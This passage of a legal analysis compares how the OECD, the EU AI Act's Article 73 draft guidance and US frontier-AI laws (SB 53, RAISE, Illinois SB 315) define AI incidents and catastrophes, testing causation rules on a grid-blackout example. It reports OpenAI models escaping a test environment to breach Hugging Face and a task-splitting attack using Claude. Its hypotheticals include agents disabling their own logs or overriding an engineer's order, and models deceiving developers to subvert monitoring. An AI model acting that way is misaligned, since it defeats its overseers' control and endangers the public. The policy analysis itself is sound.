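The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to combine the two. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that "disrupts" the way a community or society works and that "may test or exceed" what the community can handle without outside help. It bases this definition on those of UNDRR and the IFRC. UNDRR's notes on "disaster" contain nearly the same words about testing or exceeding a community's capacity, and the OECD's next sentence, on effects that may be local and immediate or widespread and lasting, also follows UNDRR closely.

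The OECD changed UNDRR's test of effects in two ways. UNDRR requires a "serious" disruption, while the OECD uses only "disrupts", perhaps because the incident must already be serious. The OECD also turned UNDRR's note about a community's capacity to cope into a condition. The phrase "may test or exceed" is awkward in a definition because it leaves unclear whether a community that coped comfortably with a blackout, but might not have, has had an AI disaster.

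The larger change is that the OECD replaces UNDRR's causes (hazards, exposure and vulnerability) with a link to AI. An AI disaster has to be a serious AI incident, which requires that the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or another serious harm. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to the definitions, presents harm as their starting point. The OECD does grade events by harm, but it only grades events that have the link to AI.

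The definition is otherwise neutral in all three senses. It does not exclude events to which a heatwave also contributed. Perset and Aranda count both intentional and unintentional misuse as "use", so the definition covers an attacker who turns an AI system against the grid and an operator who misreads its output. The AI does not have to be the main cause. If the bad forecast led to deaths in the grid example, the blackout can be an AI disaster even though the heatwave contributed to all 60 deaths.

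Under the test of effects, the same software failure can be a disaster or a hazard depending only on the weather, which an AI regulator may not like. On a mild day, the same forecasting error kills nobody. Perset and Aranda would then treat it as a near miss, which they include under "AI hazards", their term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. This distinction suits relief work, since nobody needs relief on the mild day. But an engineer who wants to fix the software needs records of both failures and has no reason to give either more weight.

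The link to AI is the only part of the OECD's definition that could not have been neutral about cause. Without it, "AI disaster" would mean the same as "disaster", and every earthquake would belong in the register. A definition of an AI event can therefore be neutral about the other causes, about intent and about which cause mattered most, but it must require that AI was involved. How much involvement to require is a separate choice. The weakest requirement would be that an AI system was in use at the time. The grid operator could check this in its own records on the day of the blackout, long before anyone knew whether the forecast had contributed to any deaths. But power companies, hospitals and phone networks now use AI routinely, so most earthquakes would still meet this requirement.

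## "Directly or indirectly": AI incidents in the OECD and EU definitions

How much AI involvement a definition requires depends on the words that link the AI to the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harms involving AI, accepts an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", which is a weak link. An editor can apply that word with little more than a newspaper article as evidence. In the grid example, the blackout could go into the database the same day a journalist reported that engineers suspected the forecast. An editor could correct the entry if a later inquiry found that the forecast had not contributed.

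A company with a legal duty to report needs a firmer definition, since it cannot know who will implicate its product. The OECD and European Union definitions both require that something about the AI "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm, but they differ on what.

### What has to lead to the harm

*Name it to tame it* reports that the OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm. A circumstance can last for months, so the definition covers a forecasting system that has been slightly wrong since the spring. Because the definition includes a "series of events", an official can treat the low forecast, the failed line and the blackout as one incident. The phrase "one or more AI systems" covers both suppliers' systems in the two-supplier variant.

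The definition covers the "use" of an AI system as well as its "malfunction", so the AI does not have to fail. Suppose the supplier promised in its documentation that forecasts would be within 5% of actual demand, and the forecast for the hottest day was 5% too low. The system performed as promised, but the operator's use of it still led to deaths, so the blackout is an AI incident.

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", which must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms. Perset and Aranda based the OECD's definitions partly on the one then proposed for the Act, so the lists of harms nearly match:

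| Harm to | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | The same, if serious | Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
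| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | The same, if serious | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is the best guide to how the EU may read its own definition. Article 73 requires companies that provide AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include a substation that cannot be replaced for years, but a blackout that ends the next morning would not qualify. The grid example instead qualifies as a serious incident because people died, and a single death is enough.

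The Act defines a serious incident using the word "incident", which it never defines. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms in the definition. The draft guidance defines an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission advises against treating the distinction as strict, and its examples of both include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime.

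On this reading, the forecast that was 5% too low, exactly as documented, is probably neither an incident nor a malfunction. But some of the Commission's other examples conflict with this reading. The Commission would require a report on an AI system that uses a proxy for household income to decide whose power to cut during a shortage, so that poorer districts always lose power first. Such a system may be doing exactly what its designers built it to do. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding the OECD's word "use".

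| Wording | Several AI systems | A heatwave as another cause | AI that worked as documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "implicated" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD: "development, use or malfunction" | Yes, expressly | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: "incident or malfunctioning" | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Commission's draft: unplanned deviation | If each passes a but-for test | Yes | Probably not |

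None of these texts mentions natural causes, and under all of them an event can count even though a heatwave contributed to it.

### The Commission's but-for test

In paragraph 13 of the draft, the Commission interprets "directly or indirectly leads to" as a but-for test. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it.

The words "in its concrete form" matter even with a single supplier, because they make the harm the death of a particular person. With a correct forecast, 40 of the 60 victims would have lived, so the AI error is a but-for cause of those 40 deaths. If the harm were simply "a death", the error would not be a cause, because the heatwave alone would still have killed 10 people.

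No investigator could identify those 40 people, so the standard of probability matters too. The Commission accepts a harm that would have been "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to occur without the malfunction, and treats the two phrases as equivalent. A victim picked at random had a 40 in 60 chance, or 67%, of surviving with a correct forecast, which meets either standard. But if the error had caused only 25 of the 60 deaths, each victim's chance would have been 42%. No individual death would then pass the "more probable" test, although the error certainly killed 25 people. A provider should therefore consider whether its error probably caused at least one death, even if nobody can tell which one.

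The effects can also be indirect. In each of the Commission's four examples, a person or an organisation acts on the AI's output before the harm occurs. For instance, a physician relies on an incorrect analysis of a scan, or a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. None of these decisions breaks the connection between the AI's output and the harm. The planner who relies on a bad forecast is in much the same position as the physician, so the planner's decision does not relieve the supplier of the duty to report.

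### Two suppliers with the same error

The test fails in the two-supplier variant, where neither error is a but-for cause because the other alone was enough to cause the deaths. On a strict reading, neither provider has a serious incident to report, although correct forecasts from both would have saved 40 lives.

A defender of the draft could reply that the test still works because of the words "concrete form". Two forecasts are rarely identical to the megawatt. If the first supplier's figure was slightly lower, the planner used that one. With only the second figure, the planner would have scheduled a little more power, the blackout might have started ten minutes later, and perhaps the people who died would not have been exactly the same. The harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, so the first supplier's error is a cause.

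This reply works only in part. It covers only the supplier with the lower figure, because removing the higher figure changes nothing, even though the two errors were almost equally bad. When the figures are identical, as in the variant, the reply fails altogether because removing either one leaves the deaths the same in every detail.

Describing the harm in such detail also means counting causes that nobody wants to count. Suppose an AI system controlling a large battery malfunctions and releases its power at the wrong moment, delaying the blackout by five minutes. Without the malfunction, the victims would have died five minutes sooner. On a literal reading, the malfunction caused the deaths in their concrete form, even though it only postponed them.

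The suppliers' limited knowledge at the time may be a stronger reason to think they must report. Under Article 73, a likely causal link is enough to require a report. The first supplier can see that its forecast was far too low and that the operator ran short of power. Unless it learns about the second supplier, it will reasonably conclude that its error probably contributed to the blackout. The second supplier will conclude the same about its own error, and both will report. But the duty then depends on neither supplier knowing about the other, so a supplier that investigates thoroughly enough to discover the other forecast has a reason not to report its own.

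The OECD's wording avoids the problem. Since "one or more AI systems" may lead to the harm, an official can ask what would have happened without both errors and find that 40 people would have lived. The but-for test has no rule for grouping causes, and this phrase provides one by grouping the AI systems. A harmless system could be included in the group, but that matters little in a register of events, where nobody has to decide what each supplier did.

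The Commission needs a test that each provider can apply to its own product. It could keep the but-for test and also count any error that would have made a difference if the other AI systems had worked properly. If the second forecast had been right, the first supplier's error would have raised the toll from 20 to 60, so the first supplier would have to report, as would the second.

### Mistakes by users

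Paragraph 14 of the draft narrows the test with two limits that are not in Article 3(49). A causal link counts only if someone used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The paragraph also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or "unexpected errors" by users.

The grid example passes this test. The planner used the forecast for its intended purpose, scheduling power stations. The planner did not check it, but a provider should expect that, because people who receive a good forecast every morning for years tend to stop checking. The maintenance crew also made a mistake, but they were not users of the AI system.

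The result is unclear if the facts change slightly. Suppose the forecast is too low, the planner also makes the unexpected mistake of entering it for the wrong region, and the shortage would not have happened without both errors, so that each is a but-for cause. The Commission does not explain whether an unexpected user error rules out an incident whenever it contributed to the harm, or only when it was the only cause. If any contribution is enough, a provider can avoid reporting a real defect by pointing to a user's mistake.

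Express exclusions in insurance policies generally work in this stricter way, and insurers can charge less for the narrower cover. The rule makes little sense for a regulator, because the Commission's first stated aim for Article 73 is an early warning system for harmful patterns. Such a system should catch a defect even if it kills someone only in combination with an unusual user error. The exclusion should therefore apply only when the user's error explains the harm by itself.

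Deliberate attacks are also hard to classify. The OECD's definition covers them, but under paragraph 14 a provider could argue that sabotage is "wrong, unexpected use". The argument is weak for a system that helps run a power grid, where people expect attacks, but it would be stronger for one that nobody had thought worth attacking.

### Does the draft assume a single system?

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission has in mind one system and one occurrence, which leaves out harms that emerge when AI systems react to each other. In Germany's fuel market, for example, pricing algorithms responded to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another in a similar way, and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars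 in value within minutes. They also worry that someone could feed false data to networked AI systems on a power grid and cause one outage after another.

The Act's wording can cover more of these cases than this criticism suggests. "An AI system" need not mean exactly one, and a system can lead to a harm "indirectly" through another system. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also mentions interaction with other AI systems. A but-for test doesn't require a single cause either. Suppose the forecasting system predicts low demand, a trading system responds by selling power abroad, and the region runs short only because both happened. Removing either error would prevent the shortage, so both providers would have to report.

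Several of the paper's examples fall outside Article 73 for reasons unrelated to the number of systems. Higher fuel prices are not among the four harms, and neither fuel pricing nor share trading obviously fits the Act's high-risk category. Another example is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for its model Claude. The Commission says its guidance does not cover incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, which fall under a different article.

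The criticism is much stronger when every system works as documented. If the forecasting and trading systems both perform to specification and the shortage results only from their interaction, neither shows an unplanned deviation in its own performance. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the Commission to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from a system's interaction with other AI systems as well as from the system in isolation. This short amendment would cover most of these cases. It would not cover the case of the two suppliers, where the systems never interact and either error alone would have caused the harm.

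They are also right that none of the Commission's examples of indirect causation involves a second AI system. The examples involve a doctor, a lender and an employer, each using one AI tool. Their other complaint, about harm that builds up over many small occurrences, depends on when several events count as one incident.

### When Article 73 applies

The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act. No final text seems to have followed, so the tests in paragraphs 13 and 14 are still proposals.

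Those amendments became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties that come with that classification. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

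Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not give it a new date. It has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027, although the Omnibus does not state this explicitly.

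Many systems will stay outside the Act for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private grid operator could keep using a forecasting system first sold in 2026 without its supplier ever having to report an incident. Suppliers regularly retrain such systems on new data, and it is not obvious how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

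The forecasting system may not be high-risk. In electricity supply, the category covers AI systems used as safety components, and the Omnibus narrowed that term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The term excludes systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient. The provider determines the intended purpose, and could plausibly describe a demand forecast as a tool for efficient scheduling.

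Most of Article 73 would not apply to the forecasting system even if it were high-risk. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, providers of high-risk systems in the listed areas have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft applies this exception to electricity because grid operators already notify serious disruptions under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive. Article 73 would therefore require a report from the supplier of the system that cuts off poorer districts first, but not from the supplier whose error led to 40 deaths.

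The exception is reasonable because nobody should have to report the same blackout twice. But the grid operator reports under the directives, while the supplier knows most about the forecast. The directives also cover disruptions whatever their cause, so the operator could submit a complete notification that mentions only the heat and the failed line as causes.

### General-purpose models

A separate duty covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems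 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

The duty is hard to reconcile with Article 3(49), which refers to AI systems, not models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds, for instance, an interface and instructions, so it is unclear what a "malfunctioning of an AI system" means for a company that supplied only the model. The Commission acknowledges the gap in its draft and refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to demonstrate compliance.

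Companies that sign the Code agree to report when the involvement of their model has led, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. They also agree to describe the chain of events and the model's part in it, as far as they know. "Involvement" is broader than "incident or malfunctioning", since a model can be involved in a harm while working normally. But the involvement must have led to the harm, or the provider must at least suspect that it did. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes this threshold as reasonable suspicion of a causal link. The Code therefore does not create an involvement trigger, which would require only that the model was present or in use.

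This duty could help with the two suppliers. Independent firms seldom make exactly the same error by chance. More likely, both built their forecasting systems on the same general-purpose model. A flaw in that model would be a but-for cause of the deaths even though neither supplier's error is one. With a sound model, both forecasts would have been right and 40 people would have lived. The exception for electricity limits Article 73 but not Article 55, so the model's provider might have to report a blackout that neither supplier has to report. However, the provider might never find out about the blackout, because it deals with the forecasting firms and may not know that a grid operator is their customer.

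Article 55 has already mattered in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is that the amended Act still exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company could argue that a model it had built only to help its own researchers was exempt, even if it had broken into somebody else's servers.

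## "Materially contribute": catastrophe in US state laws on frontier AI

The OECD and EU definitions list the harms that count but don't specify how the AI must cause them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois also specify what an AI model must do for an event to count as a catastrophe. These laws apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and the other two states have since copied its definition almost word for word.

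### What SB 53 requires

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a harm that meets three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages property at a cost of over $1 billion.
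- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Developers use this definition before and after an event. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk.

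Under the definition, the developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, the harm must be "arising from" the incident, and the incident must be one "involving" a model that does something on the list. "Involving" requires only a weak link. Suppose an AI agent working for a grid operator switches off its own activity log, which evades the operator's control, and the same afternoon makes an unrelated scheduling error that causes a deadly regional blackout. The incident involves evasion, and the developer's deployment of the model contributed to the deaths. Read literally, the definition may cover this case even though the evasion killed nobody.

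In the state laws, "materially contribute" applies to the developer's conduct, while the EU's AI Act starts from "an incident or malfunctioning" of the system. A model that works exactly as documented can therefore still give rise to a catastrophic risk under the state laws. The developer's conduct includes "storage", which covers a company that guards its model so badly that thieves copy it and use it in an attack.

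The definitions leave "material" undefined, both for the risk and for the contribution. "Materially" presumably excludes at least negligible contributions, as it did in *Bonnington*, although that case does not bind Californian judges. The wording does not require the developer's contribution to be the main cause, or even a but-for cause, and it does not exclude harms to which a heatwave or a careless maintenance crew also contributed.

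The list treats human involvement inconsistently. It includes the risk of a person building a weapon with a model's help, even though that person's actions come between the model's help and the harm. But if a hacker supervises each step of a model's cyberattack, the attack is not on the list, even if it kills hundreds, because there is meaningful human oversight. The same attack would be on the list if the hacker gave one order and left the model unsupervised.

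*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains why the bill lists the conduct it does. In the committee's view, each item once required expert knowledge. For example, a large cyberattack used to take a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can find weaknesses and write the malicious code itself.

The thresholds changed as the bill moved through the legislature. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one draft required harm to more than 100 people and counted damage to "rights in money or property". The final version halved the number of people but narrowed the financial criterion, and a late amendment stopped a fall in share prices from counting as property damage. A repeat of the 2010 Flash Crash would therefore not reach the $1 billion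 threshold through falling share prices alone.

### The exclusions as causal rules

SB 53 excludes risks from already public information, lawful federal government activity, and frontier models combined with other software if the models did not materially contribute to the harm.

The exclusion for public information resembles a but-for test. Suppose a group uses instructions from a frontier model to release a toxic gas, and 60 people die. If a library book contains much the same instructions, the developer can argue that the group could have done it anyway. But a real but-for test would depend on whether this group would have found and used the book. If it would not have, the model's answer would be a but-for cause of all 60 deaths. The exclusion would still apply, because it requires only that the information was accessible elsewhere.

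The reason for this rule is what the committee calls marginal risk. After vetoing an earlier bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which recommended that policymakers focus on risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The rule is also easier to apply before release, because a developer can check whether a textbook contains the same information but cannot know what a stranger would have done without the model.

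Much depends on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. The Assembly committee contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that combines such information and guides the user through making a pathogen. If the facts are scattered over 40 scientific papers, a step-by-step plan that combines them is probably not available in substantially similar form.

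The alternative source must also be something "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model of any size. This phrase solves one version of the two-supplier problem. Suppose two companies' models both give the group instructions that no book contains, and either answer would have been enough. Each company could point out that the attack would have happened without its model, but the exclusion does not help either company because the only other source was another foundation model.

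The exclusion for combinations with other software adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. In practice, it may clarify that a harm is not excluded merely because somebody else connected the model to other programs. If an agent combines a frontier model with a grid operator's scheduling software, a harm can count when both contributed to it. To have the harm excluded, the developer would have to show that the fault lay in the scheduling software and that the model did not contribute materially.

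The federal exclusion depends on who acted and whether the act was lawful, regardless of how much the model contributed. If a federal agency lawfully uses a frontier model in a cyber operation and people die, the agency's decision has the effect of an intervening act and removes the risk from the definition. Definitions of disaster exclude armed conflict in a similar way. The federal exclusion does not cover a state police force or a foreign army.

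Neither this exclusion nor the one for public information has a rule for mixed cases. A weapon-maker might take nine steps from a textbook and the hardest one from the model. Under the Covid-19 insurance case, a claim generally fails if the policy expressly excludes one of two effective causes. If the same approach applied here, the model's help with the hardest step would not count because the other steps came from a textbook. Excluding only the risk from the public steps, and then assessing what the model added, would better suit the purpose of SB 53.

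### From a risk to an incident

A catastrophic risk is a forecast, and nobody can report a forecast as an event. SB 53 therefore has a separate term, "critical safety incident", for four kinds of event. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the wording as it stands in California's code:

| What happens | Link to the harm | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out | "results in" | Death or bodily injury |
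| A catastrophic risk materialises | "resulting from" | Harm, probably above the catastrophic threshold |
| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | "causing" | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, and deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

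It is unclear when a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose that a weapon made with a model's help could have killed thousands but killed 12 people before the police found it. On the more natural reading, a risk of harming more than 50 people materialises only when more than 50 people are harmed, so the developer has nothing to report unless someone stole the model's weights or lost control of the model. One could also argue that the risk did materialise, though less badly than it might have.

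A catastrophic risk must also be foreseeable, so a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen arguably does not count as such a risk materialising, even though a regulator may learn most from that kind of event. A literal reading would also favour developers who had thought less about unlikely scenarios, because they could more easily call a catastrophe unforeseeable.

The threshold for loss of control is far lower, since a single injury is enough. But the linking word also changes from "contribute" to "causing", which lawyers often understand as a but-for test. If two agents escaped control at the same time, and either alone would have caused the same deaths, each developer could deny that its own agent caused them. The California legislature probably did not intend this difference between the definitions.

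According to the Assembly committee, the bill's supporters addressed opposition by narrowing some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Yet the committee still listed the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon as an example of a critical incident that developers must immediately report to law enforcement. That discovery does not seem to fit any row of the table until somebody is hurt. An AI escape that damages only computers is similarly hard to classify. Nobody is known to have been injured in July's break-in at Hugging Face, so under California's definition it would have to qualify through deception or very large property damage.

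### Earlier wordings in California and New York

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed "critical harm". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) records this as harm "caused or materially enabled" by a large model. It covered weapons that resulted in "mass casualties", which the bill's definitions did not quantify, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A cyberattack counted even if the model only provided precise instructions to a human attacker. Under SB 53, that attacker would usually supply enough oversight to exclude the attack from the law's list.

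"Enabled" suits a harm that somebody else inflicts, such as an attack that a model made possible. It fits less well when the AI makes an existing harm worse. A bad forecast contributes to the number of deaths in the blackout, but it does not enable the heatwave to kill people. "Contribute" can cover both situations, so SB 53's verb is probably broader.

Supporters' material also suggests a fairly strict reading of the older phrase, "materially enabled". SB 1047 excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often apply this exclusion by asking whether the developer's act was a but-for cause, and whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. If two models gave the same dangerous instructions, neither release would pass this test,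 because the actor could have used the other model. The summary is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled, but it shows how easily "materially enabled" can be reduced to a but-for test.

SB 1047's rule for public information was stricter on developers than SB 53's in one way and more lenient in another. It covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain, so an article that only specialists could find might not have excused the developer. But it allowed the alternative source to be anything other than a large model covered by the bill, including a smaller AI model.

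New York began with a similar approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill introduced in March 2025 used the phrase "caused or materially enabled" and set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. If an intervening human actor inflicted the harm, the bill treated it as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the actor to do so.

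Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, warned that existing law may treat a malicious user's acts as breaking the connection between the developer and the harm. New York's clause addressed this worry, because under it a deliberate attack would not automatically break that connection.

"Substantially easier or more likely" is also looser than a but-for test. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of blacking out a region when working alone and a 15% chance with a model's help, and that the help never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. If the attacker uses the model and succeeds, the chance that the help made the difference is one third (5 in 15), which fails a but-for test that requires more than a 50% probability. Yet the help raised the chance of success by half, which a court might well call substantial. The clause applied only to humans,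 however, and did not address a second AI agent that acts on the first one's output.

*California's SB 53*, a comparison by the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, describes an earlier version of New York's bill that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That sounds stricter than requiring a material contribution, because an attack can be improbable even after a model has made it much easier, as in the example of the attacker with a 15% chance of success.

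### The current laws in New York and Illinois

New York then repealed and replaced its original article through an amending law of March 2026, set out in New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The new definitions, in New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. They use California's "materially contribute", its threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, its list of conduct, its three exclusions and its four kinds of critical safety incident. The section has no rule about intervening human actors, so a court would have to consider them as part of the question of material contribution.

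Some published comparisons are now out of date. For example, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts New York's threshold of 100 deaths with California's 50, a difference that the amendment removed.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate-passed text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New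 York.

| Law or bill | Linking words | People killed or seriously injured | Rule on intervening humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "caused or materially enabled" | "Mass casualties" | None |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | "caused or materially enabled" | 100 or more | Harm counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely |
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 | None |
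| RAISE Act, as amended | "materially contribute" | More than 50 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 | None |

With a shared definition, developers don't have to assess the same model in three ways, but any gap in California's wording now exists in all three states.

### Total deaths or added deaths?

One such gap appears if the AI in the grid example does something on the list. The heatwave and the maintenance lapse are the same, but the forecast is correct. The operator uses an agent built on a frontier model to manage its reserve power stations. On the hottest afternoon, an engineer orders the agent to keep two stations running, but the agent blocks the order and shuts them down. The neglected line fails, the power goes off and 60 people die. If the agent had obeyed, 20 would have died.

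The agent evaded its user's control, so its conduct is on the list. The total of 60 deaths is above the threshold, but the 40 the agent added are below it. The statute does not specify which number to use.

Two good arguments support counting only the added deaths. First, the developer must contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and 20 of the 60 would have died whatever the agent did, so it is odd to claim that the agent contributed to their deaths. Second, the idea of marginal risk supports this reading because it concerns what AI adds to the dangers people already face.

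However, the case for counting every death in the incident is stronger. The "death of more than 50 people" can be read as a single outcome, a toll above 50, and the agent contributed to that outcome. It was even a but-for cause, because without it the toll would have been 20. The phrase "arising from a single incident" ties the number to the incident, and no words limit it to the AI's share. People can also contribute to a result without producing all of it, as Wardlaw's employer did in *Bonnington*.

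Counting only added deaths also brings back the problem of overdetermination. Suppose that two agents from different developers both evade control, and that either would have caused the same shortage. Removing one agent saves nobody, so each adds zero deaths, although together they add 40. The two readings give these results:

| Case | Total deaths | Added by each agent | Above 50 if total deaths count? | Above 50 if added deaths count? |
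|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 20 deaths without it | 60 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Two agents, either one enough | 60 | 0 | Yes | No |
| One agent, 60 deaths without it | 61 | 1 | Yes | No |
| One agent, 20 deaths without it | 80 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

The best objection to counting the total is the 61-death case, in which a storm has already killed 60 people when an agent's misconduct kills one more. It seems wrong to treat the agent as part of a catastrophe that would have happened without it. But the agent's contribution must also be material, and a court could decide that one death was not a material contribution to a toll that had already passed 50. This approach relies heavily on an undefined word, but it avoids excusing both agents when either alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

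Even the total can be uncertain. Ten people in the grid example would have died of the heat even if the power had stayed on. If their deaths arise from the weather rather than the blackout, the incident killed exactly 50 people, which doesn't meet the threshold of *more* than 50. Few real cases would be so close, because a regional blackout in extreme heat would probably also cause serious injuries, which count the same as deaths.

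Counting added deaths would still require a developer to consider other causes when it assesses the risk in advance. If the agent's act has the same effects as the forecasting error in the original example, it adds no deaths in mild weather, 20 in a heatwave, and 40 if a line also fails. The developer therefore has to make assumptions about the weather and the state of the lines to estimate how many people might die. It may know nothing about this operator's inspections, but it can foresee that some agents will run on badly maintained grids in summer.

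The choice between 40 and 60 affects whether the developer should have treated this scenario as a catastrophic risk. The developer must report this blackout either way, because a loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident. The choice would affect reporting if the agent had instead carried out an unsupervised cyberattack on the grid on its user's orders. Nobody would have lost control of the agent, so the developer would have to report the attack only if the harm passed the catastrophic threshold, unless someone had also tampered with the agent's weights or the agent had deceived the developer.

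### Why the forecasting error never counts

Suppose the forecasting system in the original example runs on a frontier model. Its error is not on the list of conduct, so it does not matter whether the law counts all 60 deaths or only the 40 that the forecast added. The error did not help anyone make a weapon, and it was not a cyberattack. A human forecaster who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft. The system did not evade anyone's control either, since it produced the forecast that the operator requested, which the operator could have ignored.

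The result would be the same if 6,000 people died. It would also be the same in the two-supplier variant, even if both errors came from one flaw in a shared frontier model. SB 53 therefore restricts how the AI must have contributed to a harm, but not what else may have caused it. A harm can count as a catastrophe if an agent disobeys, but not if a model obeys and gets the answer wrong.

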